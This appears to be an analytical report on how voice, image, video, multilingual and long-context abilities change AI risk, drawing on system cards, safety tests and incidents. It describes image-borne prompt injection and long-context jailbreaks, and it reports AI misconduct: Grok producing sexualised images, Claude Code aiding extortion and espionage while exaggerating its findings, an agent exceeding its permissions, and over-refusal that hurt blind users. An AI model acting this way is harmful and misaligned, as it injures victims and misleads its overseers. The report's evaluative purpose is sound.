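OpenAI also warned in 2024 that a human-like voice might lead people to trust GPT-4o too much or become dependent on it. Some early users had spoken to the model as if to a friend, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases seemed harmless but said it would study the effects over longer periods.

The best direct comparison of voice and text is a four-week trial published by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025. It randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT either in text or with one of two voices. At first, voice seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text. The advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those who had the more neutral voice. Participants decided how much to use ChatGPT, and lonely people may have used it more, so the trial cannot show that heavy use caused their worse outcomes.

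The most prominent allegations of harm have involved text. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his long, mostly typed conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. OpenAI had correctly warned that people might form damaging attachments to the model, but it emphasised the role of voice, and these attachments can also form through text.

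Emotional reliance was still difficult for voice models in 2026. It was GPT-Live-1's weakest category in the tests based on real users' speech, where the model scored 0.82 against 0.88 for the old voice mode, though the drop was not statistically significant. On invented prompts, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI notes that real conversations often have longer histories and more ambiguous content. A model may respond well to a single needy remark and still encourage dependence over several weeks, which a test of isolated prompts would not detect. The card also has no typed version of the same conversations, so readers cannot tell whether speech makes the problem worse.

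## Image and video input and output

The risk from image input lies mostly in what a user can learn from the model's answers about an image. Image output can harm other people, who may believe a fake picture or appear in one without their consent. A model can be safe with image input but unsafe with image output, or the reverse.

### What image input added to GPT-4

Image input was almost purely an extension of GPT-4's existing capabilities. OpenAI finished training the model on text and images in 2022, released it for text in March 2023, and made image input widely available that September. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) therefore focuses on the risks that image input adds.

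| New ability | What testers found | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people | The model could recognise celebrities and match faces | Trained refusals, which worked more than 98% of the time |
| Locating photographs | It could usually name the city but nothing more precise | None specific to location |
| Reading scientific images | It understood some complex figures but merged labels and missed symbols | Warnings against high-risk use |
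| Reading instructions hidden in pictures | Screenshots of known text attacks got past an early version | Software that reads text in images and checks it |

The refusals on faces made GPT-4's vision less useful to blind people. Be My Eyes, an organization that builds tools for blind people, had 16,000 testers using it by September 2023, and many wanted to know what the people around them looked like. OpenAI planned to let the product describe faces without naming anyone. Sighted people can often recognise an acquaintance across a room, and the safeguard kept blind users from using the model to do the same.

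In a footnote, the card applied GPT-4's assessment of the most severe risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) to GPT-4V because, in OpenAI's words, "image input does not meaningfully alter the capabilities for these categories". The card reports no paired test of this claim, but the testers' findings made it plausible. For example, the model misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures, so it would have been an unreliable aid for dangerous chemistry.

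Eleven months later, in another footnote in the GPT-4o card, OpenAI reported no incremental risks from text and vision beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards. OpenAI also described GPT-4o as especially better at understanding images. The conclusion about risk may have been right, but the baseline already included vision, and the earlier judgement about vision had relied partly on how poorly the model interpreted images. Readers who want to know what images add to a model without them have to go back to the 2023 footnote, which gives no measurement.

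The finding on locations became outdated fastest. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT users were asking OpenAI's o3 model to work out where photographs had been taken, and that it could sometimes name the restaurant, which is much more useful to a stalker than the city. OpenAI had correctly described what GPT-4V could do in 2023, but the protection came from a weakness in the model and disappeared without anyone removing a safeguard. A company that relies on such a weakness should list its loss among the conditions for reopening the decision.

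### Whether pictures help with dangerous biology

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025, seems well suited to checking the 2023 footnote. It asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, and many of its questions include an image. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no others. A random guess on a question with five statements would be right about once in 32 attempts.

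The original version had 322 questions. According to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. Scores have risen since. *Section 2*, an online summary of a system card that Anthropic published in April 2026, gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic has tested later models itself. Reflection AI used only the text questions from a revised version.

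| Who took the test | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | With images, in their own specialities | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | With images | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | With images | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | With images | 57.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | With images | 58% |
| Expert virologists | Text only | 21.1% |
| Beam | Text only | 52% |
| GLM-5.2, the best open model tested | Text only | 56.4% |

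These scores show that models know a lot about virology, but not how much image input helps them. Models do about as well on the text-only questions as on the mixed set, which suggests that their lead over the experts doesn't come from skill with images. This is weak evidence, though, because the two halves of the table cover different models and different questions, and one set of questions may be harder.

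Small differences between models also mean little on this test. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 56% to 59% and Claude Opus 5's fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order. Since a software change can move a score by four points, nobody could detect a four-point gain from images by comparing one system card with another.

A paired test, which asks the same questions with and without their images, is more informative. *ScienceArena* (2026) ran one on 12 international science olympiad questions chosen because they depended on an image. Twelve models averaged 72.75% with the image and 49.85% without it. A high score on an illustrated test is therefore poor evidence that a model can see well.

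The researchers also replaced each image with an accurate written description. The models scored about one point lower overall, which could be due to chance, but five points lower in chemistry. The result may not carry over to virology, because it comes from only 12 questions, none of them about dangerous work. If it does, image input adds little for an expert who can describe what they see. It may add much more for a novice, who might not know which spots on a plate matter or what to call them. Researchers could test this on the 172 image questions in the revised virology test by giving a model the image, an expert's description, a novice's description, or no image or description.

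Models also still read laboratory images poorly. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 tasks that specialists find straightforward, based on the kinds of images biologists interpret at work. The two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 26.5% correctly, and no model got more than 17% right on all three attempts. Between 83% and 93% of each model's errors came from misreading the image, for example by miscounting, rather than from mistakes in arithmetic or science. The scores are much lower than on the virology test partly because *VIALS* asks for open answers instead of offering statements to choose from.

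The results give no reason to think that OpenAI's 2023 judgement on severe harm was wrong, but they suggest that it could become outdated. Models newer than those two are already available, and a model that read such images as well as a specialist could monitor a novice's work in a way that no text model can. That would remove the limit that made the footnote believable.

### What image generation added to GPT-4o

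OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) sets out to describe the feature's "marginal risks" and compares it with DALL·E, the company's earlier series of image models. It names three differences. GPT-4o could transform users' uploaded images, produce images that looked like photographs, and follow detailed instructions, including ones that called for legible text or diagrams.

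OpenAI also relaxed some limits. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes a blocklist of public figures and a filter that removed pictures of them, but GPT-4o could depict adult public figures unless they opted out. OpenAI cited educational, historical, satirical and political uses as reasons for this change. GPT-4o users could also generate hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context, and OpenAI became more permissive about borderline violence. It said that the looser approach to borderline cases would help it learn from real use.

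Other limits became stricter. The model refused to imitate the style of living artists, and at launch it would not edit realistic photographs of children. The second rule depended on a classifier to recognise children. In a test of almost 4,000 images, the classifier caught 97% of the realistic images of children. About one in five of the images it labelled as realistic children showed something else, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

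The addendum is unusually clear about how safety measures affect legitimate users. On attacks written by outside testers, filters alone let through unsafe output in 4.5% of cases and wrongly blocked 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, unsafe output fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for sexual images of real people but hard to justify for cartoons of politicians, which is a good reason to set separate limits for different kinds of picture.

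The addendum refers to "net-new risks", but a footnote explains that the launch triggered no further evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. These can both be true because the framework covers only severe harm and OpenAI handled the new risks through its ordinary content policies. But the 2023 version of the framework, which still applied that March, tracked persuasion, a category OpenAI removed three weeks after the launch. The GPT-4V card had cited research showing that people are more likely to believe a claim, true or false, when a picture accompanies it. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness in text and audio, and it had a reason to test the model again with photorealistic images.

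### Dangerous instructions in a picture

By April 2026, OpenAI no longer relied on the earlier ratings. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes an assessment designed specifically for images. Staff prompted the model for images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert checked the results. The expert judged a few accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI then applied safeguards as if the model had High capability in biology, including a monitor that checks every image for biological danger.

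The 2025 decision may still have been right, because GPT-4o had a low rating in biology and a diagram could hardly contain more dangerous knowledge than the model had. The newer system could also search the web and reason before drawing. The expert did not compare pictures with text, so the finding does not show that pictures are more helpful. The strongest reason for the new safeguards is that a filter designed for text may not detect the same information in a drawing.

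For the next version, OpenAI found a more direct way to compare pictures with text. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how testers took existing written tests in biology and cybersecurity, told each model to draw both its reasoning and its answer, and marked the answer in the picture. Neither of the two models tested reached the High threshold, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. The method is clumsy, and a model may reason less well when it has to draw its reasoning, so the scores could understate what it knows. Using the old tests this way is still much better than leaving the new format out.

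OpenAI also ran the same adversarial prompts through Images 2.0 and the two new models. The share that produced an unsafe picture a user would have seen was 1.64% for Images 2.0, and 1.09% and 1.41% for the new models. For requests involving wrongdoing, the share rose from 2.45% to 2.86% and 3.27%. OpenAI called such rises minor and statistically insignificant, which does not rule out a real increase. The improvements are just as uncertain. In the sexual category, the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52% for the better model, but these percentages imply about 193 prompts, so the number of unsafe pictures fell from four to one.

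A single overall score can also hide how much each safeguard contributes. In tests of Images 2.0, about 99% of attempts ended safely both in its standard mode and in the mode that reasons first. The reasoning mode achieved this mainly by producing fewer unsafe pictures. When it did produce one, OpenAI's filters missed it 12.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% in standard mode. Someone who got around the model's own judgement in reasoning mode would therefore face less effective filters.

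### Stricter limits for video

OpenAI was more cautious when it released the video model Sora 2, six months after GPT-4o's image feature. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) identifies deceptive content and the misuse of people's likenesses as the main new concerns.

| | GPT-4o images, March 2025 | Sora 2, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures | Adults allowed unless they opt out | Blocked in videos made from text |
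| Other real people | Users may edit photographs of adults | Only people who have opted in |
| Uploaded material | Pictures allowed, with limits | No video; limits on realistic pictures of people |
| Tests for severe harm | None beyond those for GPT-4o | None mentioned |

The change from opting out to opting in matters more than any filter score, because a consent rule protects private people who have never heard of an image model and so cannot opt out of it. The filters also failed to block between 0.3% and 4.9% of unsafe videos on adversarial prompts, depending on the category.

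A consent rule doesn't prevent videos of invented events. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 false claims and got videos for 16 of them. The rule also didn't cover people who had died. OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that month, after users had made disrespectful ones and his estate had complained. Foreseeing these problems didn't require a new threat model, since deceptive content was already one of the card's two main concerns.

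### Grok's sexualised images

The largest known failure of an image extension involved xAI's chatbot Grok. In late December 2025 the social network X, which xAI owns, gave users a button for editing any picture on the site with Grok. People used it to remove the clothes from pictures of women and, in some cases, children, and Grok often posted the results publicly beneath the victim's photograph.

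The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million and scaled up the results. The estimated total has little sampling error because about 65% of the sample counted as sexualised. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000.

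The definition is a bigger source of uncertainty, because it included realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and the researchers did not look at the prompts or the original photographs. Their total therefore includes some images of people who had consented or who did not exist. The New York Times used a narrower measure and estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women. Both figures are very large, but they don't show how many people were victims.

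Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced access to the ability but did not remove it. On 14 January the company announced that it would stop Grok on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters later tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, in some cases telling it that the subject had not consented. Grok still produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in their first round of tests.

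Tools for "undressing" people in photographs existed before Grok offered one. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites and reported that people had visited them more than 200 million times in six months. Grok's button was next to photographs that people were already looking at, so they did not have to search for a disreputable site. Grok also delivered the picture to an audience that included the victim. A company that used the earlier websites as its baseline could have missed these differences and concluded that one more tool would make little difference.

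Safeguards seem to have mattered at least as much as access. ChatGPT had offered photo editing to a very large number of people since March 2025 without a known episode on this scale. WIRED reported in December 2025 that users had gotten both OpenAI's and Google's chatbots to alter photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis. But a restriction that some people get around is very different from a product that makes such images at the press of a button. A few hundred paired tests with photographs of consenting adults would probably have revealed the problem before launch.

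A framework limited to severe harm would not have required those tests. xAI's August 2025 framework concentrated on mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Union's Digital Services Act came closer to requiring them. Under the Act, very large platforms must assess new functions before launch if they are likely to have a critical impact on certain risks, including illegal content and gender-based violence. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January 2026, partly to determine whether X had done this for Grok. The requirement depends on how a function affects people on the platform, so it can apply even when the model is no more capable than before.

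### Abuse material in hotline figures

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, confirmed 3,440 AI-generated child abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better detection may explain part of the more than 260-fold increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

The new ability probably matters most here, since convincing video was hard to make before 2025. The foundation has found offenders adapting freely available models, which they can run privately without any company's filters. If offenders make most of the videos this way, tighter safeguards on ChatGPT or Grok would prevent few of them, and the important decision is whether to release a video model's weights.

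American figures rose even more sharply, but they are a poor measure of the risk from image generators. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025, compared with 67,000 in 2024. Bloomberg reported that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found existing abuse images while scanning data before using it to train AI.

This material would not meet OpenAI's severe-harm thresholds either. Developers' content policies and the criminal law nevertheless prohibit it absolutely, regardless of what is already available elsewhere. No company argues that a small increase in such images is acceptable, which shows that marginal risk is the wrong test for some harms.

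### Fraud with fake faces and fake paperwork

The best-known video fraud happened in Hong Kong in January 2024. An employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after joining a call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fakes. The attack came before OpenAI had released any video model, so specialised tools were already good enough for a well-prepared attack on a rich target. A general video product would help that kind of criminal less than it would help fraudsters who could not previously afford the preparation. The loss was a fortieth of the $1 billion threshold for a single incident in OpenAI's 2026 governance framework.

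Fake paperwork is a clearer case of harm from a new ability. Earlier image models garbled text, whereas GPT-4o's image generator could produce a convincing restaurant receipt. AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, told the Financial Times that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found in September 2025, compared with none the year before. AppZen benefits from alarm about fake receipts, and its figure covers only the fraud it caught. Some of the employees who submitted these receipts would also have forged them by hand. Still, the rise from zero within months of the image generator's launch fits the change in ability well.

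OpenAI had named legible text as a new source of risk, but it tested for erotic, violent and hateful images and instructions for crimes. The addendum gives no separate score for forged documents. Users began posting fake receipts soon after the launch, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that these could also serve honest purposes, such as teaching financial literacy. That is true, and it makes the fraud hard to block, because the same image could be used in a lesson or a false expense claim.

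Tracing the picture is therefore more promising than refusing to make it. GPT-4o's images carried a record of their origin in their metadata, which a screenshot removes. OpenAI added an invisible watermark with Images 2.0 and adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark for Images 2.5. These marks may survive a screenshot, but they help an accounts department only if the department has access to a detector and uses it before paying the claim.

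## More languages and longer contexts

Adding a language or lengthening a model's context can add risk, even though either seems a smaller change than adding a voice because the model still reads and writes text. A new language can bring in millions of people who could not use the model before, and it can help swindlers elsewhere reach them. A longer context may let a model continue a task it would previously have lost track of. Either change can also expose weak safeguards if the developer trained and tested them mainly on English or on short exchanges. Tests of dangerous knowledge would probably show no difference, since most of their questions are short and in English.

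### What GPT-4o gained in five African languages

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's voice in 2024, it also published tests of how well the model handled text in five African languages. One test used simple school science questions, which outside researchers helped translate.

| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Amharic | 6.1% | 27.4% | 71.4% |
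| Hausa | 26.1% | 28.8% | 75.4% |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Swahili | 62.1% | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Yoruba | 27.3% | 31.7% | 65.8% |

Most of these questions offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-4 scored little better than that in four of the five languages, although it answered nine in ten questions correctly in English. The knowledge was already in the model, but Hausa speakers could not access it in their own language. GPT-4o was therefore close to a first usable model for Hausa speakers, but only a small upgrade for Swahili speakers. Because the effect differs this much, a developer has to assess each added language separately.

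The gains also depended on the test. On a small reading test, GPT-4o beat GPT-4 by 19 percentage points in Yoruba but by less than three points, or two questions, in Amharic.

The price fell too. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and developers pay for each one. In its launch announcement for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that a sample passage in Telugu, an Indian language, needed 45 tokens instead of 159. Each token also cost half as much as with GPT-4 Turbo, so the same passage cost about one-seventh as much to process.

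OpenAI's tests in the five African languages measured ability but not safety. The outside testers spoke 45 languages between them, but OpenAI published no refusal scores for these five. It acknowledged that its voice safeguards could be too strict outside English and cut off more conversations than necessary.

### Safety across languages

Safety training can be less effective outside English, especially in languages with little text to train on, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). More reassuringly, *Section 8*, from an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that broke the rules, with minimal differences between seven languages. Results varied much more by subject, and the model failed on over a quarter of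 the requests about illegal drugs and other controlled substances.

The seven languages were Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, all of which have a great deal of text online, so the result is weak evidence about Amharic or Yoruba. Even a language one point below the average would have nearly 50% more failures than average.

Refusal scores may miss subtler differences between languages. An Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that Claude is warmest in Hindi, while in English and Russian it more often questions assumptions and corrects details. Claude might therefore be less likely to challenge a dangerous false belief in Hindi than in English, even if it refuses harmful requests equally often in both.

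National AI safety institutes run joint tests that cover a wider range of languages, and they publish more of their methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the two multilingual exercises to February and July 2025 and finds no later published one, so even the best public evidence describes models that are well over a year old. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the February exercise. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the July exercise, which tested models as agents that use software tools to carry out tasks.

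| | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Ten | Nine |
| What the models did | Answered written prompts | Carried out tasks with simulated tools |
| Dangers covered | Violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property, attempts to get around the rules | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Average share of acceptable results, by model | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |

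In February the institutes tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Native speakers checked the translations, and people made the final judgement on each answer. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, including Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training text, but all results stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The models were weakest at resisting deliberate attempts to get around the rules, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

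On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language with one model and about 14% below it with the other. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by as much as 31 percentage points on a single type of harm. So a developer can't assume that its model is safe in a language because a competitor's is.

A model's poor language skills can also protect people by accident. One model, when asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent, produced a barely comprehensible story about a film star, which would be useless to a stalker. But this protection disappears as the model's Telugu improves, so a developer should repeat its safety tests whenever a model's ability in a language rises sharply, even if it has officially supported that language for years.

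Those tests are harder to automate than English ones. Vij and colleagues had another model mark the same answers, and it disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of them in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common cause was answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. Errors this frequent could easily hide a drop of three or four points in refusals.

Translation can also change what a question tests. Canadian staff who marked the Cantonese answers noticed a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the copying described in the prompt was legal under Canadian law.

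In the July exercise, Seah and colleagues found no consistent difference in pass rates between languages. The overall rate was slightly higher in English, but only because one of the two models did better in it. With 156 tasks per language, sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way. The pass rates also understate how safe the agents were, because an agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or doing it badly.

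Results dropped much more from one exercise to the other than from one language to another within either exercise. The comparison is rough because the institutes changed the models and the tasks, but it suggests that a model using tools to work through a task may need more attention than a model answering in a new language.

### Crimes in languages the offenders did not speak well

Several documented schemes used AI to overcome a language barrier. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote jobs at large American technology companies. Many seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. The report also described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped romance scammers write emotionally convincing messages in languages they spoke poorly.

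In June 2025 OpenAI reported on a fake-job scheme, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write recruitment messages in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. The fake news sites described earlier published propaganda in about 20 languages.

Free translation software already covered all six languages in the Cambodian scheme, so AI may have added little to a short message offering easy money. It adds more when the victim replies, since translation software can't keep up an invented character through weeks of flirtation or choose the right tone for a worried widow. In the North Korean case, translation software might have helped a worker with an email but not with a programming task, so much of the uplift came from Claude's coding ability.

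Developers' reports are not enough to determine how much came from language, but an experiment might help. A researcher could send volunteers harmless sales messages in Hausa, some written by a translator and some by a language model, and count the replies. If 2% of people replied to the translator's messages and 3% to the model's, the study would need about 3,800 messages of each kind to detect the difference reliably.

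A developer also has to consider pairs of languages, because the offender and the victim may not share one. A model that handles 50 languages well covers 1,225 pairs, and adding one more language creates another 50. Most of these pairs will never interest a criminal, so the developer can focus on gangs that already have victims' phone numbers and ways to move money in a country but cannot speak the language.

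### From a few pages to a million tokens

The context lengths that companies offered grew more than a hundredfold in little over a year.

| Date | Model | Maximum context in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192, or 32,768 in a larger version |
| May 2023 | Claude | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million, for selected users |
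| June 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1 million |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 million, in a trial for developers |

A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, longer than *War and Peace*. Companies presented longer contexts mainly as a convenience for people with long contracts or large collections of code.

They said much less about added risk. In its GPT-4o card, OpenAI wrote that longer context could complicate emotional reliance, because a model that remembers personal details is more useful and easier to depend on. In April 2024 Anthropic warned that longer contexts had made models more vulnerable to some attempts to bypass their safeguards. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get one because it was not a frontier model.

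That explanation is reasonable for biology, where a user can usually fit a dangerous question into a few lines, but weaker for cyberattacks. Some software flaws arise from how two distant parts of a program interact, and a model that can read the whole program at once is more likely to notice them. OpenAI could have tested this by giving GPT-4.1 the same programs both whole and in pieces.

The rules for reassessment don't make such a test likely. Neither Google's routine check nor California's disclosure law names context length.

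### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, the month a Californian couple sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, the company said, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later.

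OpenAI said this was something it had "learned over time". A model's reply depends on the whole conversation before it, and if most of its safety training consists of short exchanges, a conversation of several hundred messages is very different from what it was trained on.

OpenAI then announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer, and would add parental controls. In October 2025, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* introduced a test set of long conversations that OpenAI had chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable.

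On a separate set of over 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen to be difficult, the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates on these conversations do not represent ordinary use. The standard is somewhat subjective, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

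The remaining failures matter because so many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 people for every 100 million users.

Danger can also build up across several conversations that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that a model can consult in a later chat. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, which OpenAI published the same month, introduces a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom the company may alert if it detects a serious risk.

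In long single conversations, the May update increased safe responses by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% where users might harm others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. A 50% increase could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or only from 20% to 30%, which would still leave most responses unsafe.

The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity. For now, other monitoring would have to catch someone who spreads questions about a pathogen over ten chats.

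Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 show why developers should report results for long conversations separately. In the model's September 2026 system card, Anthropic found that it did better than Claude Opus 5 in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Its score on single requests was slightly lower, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. A developer that had tested only single requests would have focused on illegal substances and missed the decline in conversations about surveillance and influence operations.

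### How a model works for days without supervision

Long contexts matter most when a model works as an agent. The model reads its goal and a record of what it has done so far, then chooses an action, such as running a program. The software around it carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the model chooses again. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a context of 32,768 tokens has room for 16 steps, while a context of a million tokens has room for 500.

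An agent can also continue after its context is full. It can write a summary and start a new context from it, save notes in a file, or hand parts of the job to other agents with their own contexts. These methods can make up for much of what a short context lacks, though a summary may leave out details that matter later.

A context long enough for 500 steps is of little use to a model that keeps making mistakes. If the model got each step right 99% of the time and could not recover from an error, it would finish a 500-step task in fewer than 1% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it would finish about 61% of the time. An improvement in reliability that few people would notice in a chat can therefore let a model complete most attempts at a long task it used to fail almost every time.

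Anthropic's *Claude Fable* reports that Fable 5, released in June 2026, can work for days at a time by planning in stages, delegating to other agents and checking its own work. These are mainly gains in ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives an example from November, when the new models wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

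### Extortion, espionage and the part context length played

Criminals began working the same way in 2025. Anthropic's August report described one who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped break into networks, choose which data to take, judge how much each victim could pay, and write the demands. The criminal kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code read as it worked.

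In November 2025 Anthropic described a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude kept organised notes, so the operators could resume an attack after a break. It also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so people still had to check the results.

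Similar cases followed in 2026, including the automated phishing described earlier. In February, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills had used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attackers relied on weak passwords and tended to move on from better-protected targets.

Context length probably explains only a small part of these operations. Claude had offered a 200,000-token context since November 2023, and Anthropic disrupted the extortion scheme before it began testing a million-token context in August 2025. The main changes between those dates were that Claude got better at programming and that Anthropic released Claude Code, which let Claude run commands on a computer. The espionage group also kept notes, which partly substituted for a longer context. In the firewall attacks,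 the gain seems to have come from trying a very large number of easy targets, which requires little memory of any one of them.

Length may matter more for safeguards. In OpenAI's test of dots, described earlier, an agent exceeded its permissions more often when it had more tasks to do, even though the model and product stayed the same. When an agent works unattended, there is also nobody present who might notice this and stop it.

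A developer could measure how a longer context affects an agent's ability by running the same agent with a short and a long context, each with and without saved notes. Suppose, in an invented example, that without notes the agent completes 20% of a set of simulated attacks with the short context and 30% with the long one, and that with notes it completes 32% and 34%. The longer context then adds 10 percentage points without notes but only 2 with them. The 2-point gain is the better guide to misuse, because any competent attacker can tell an agent to keep notes.
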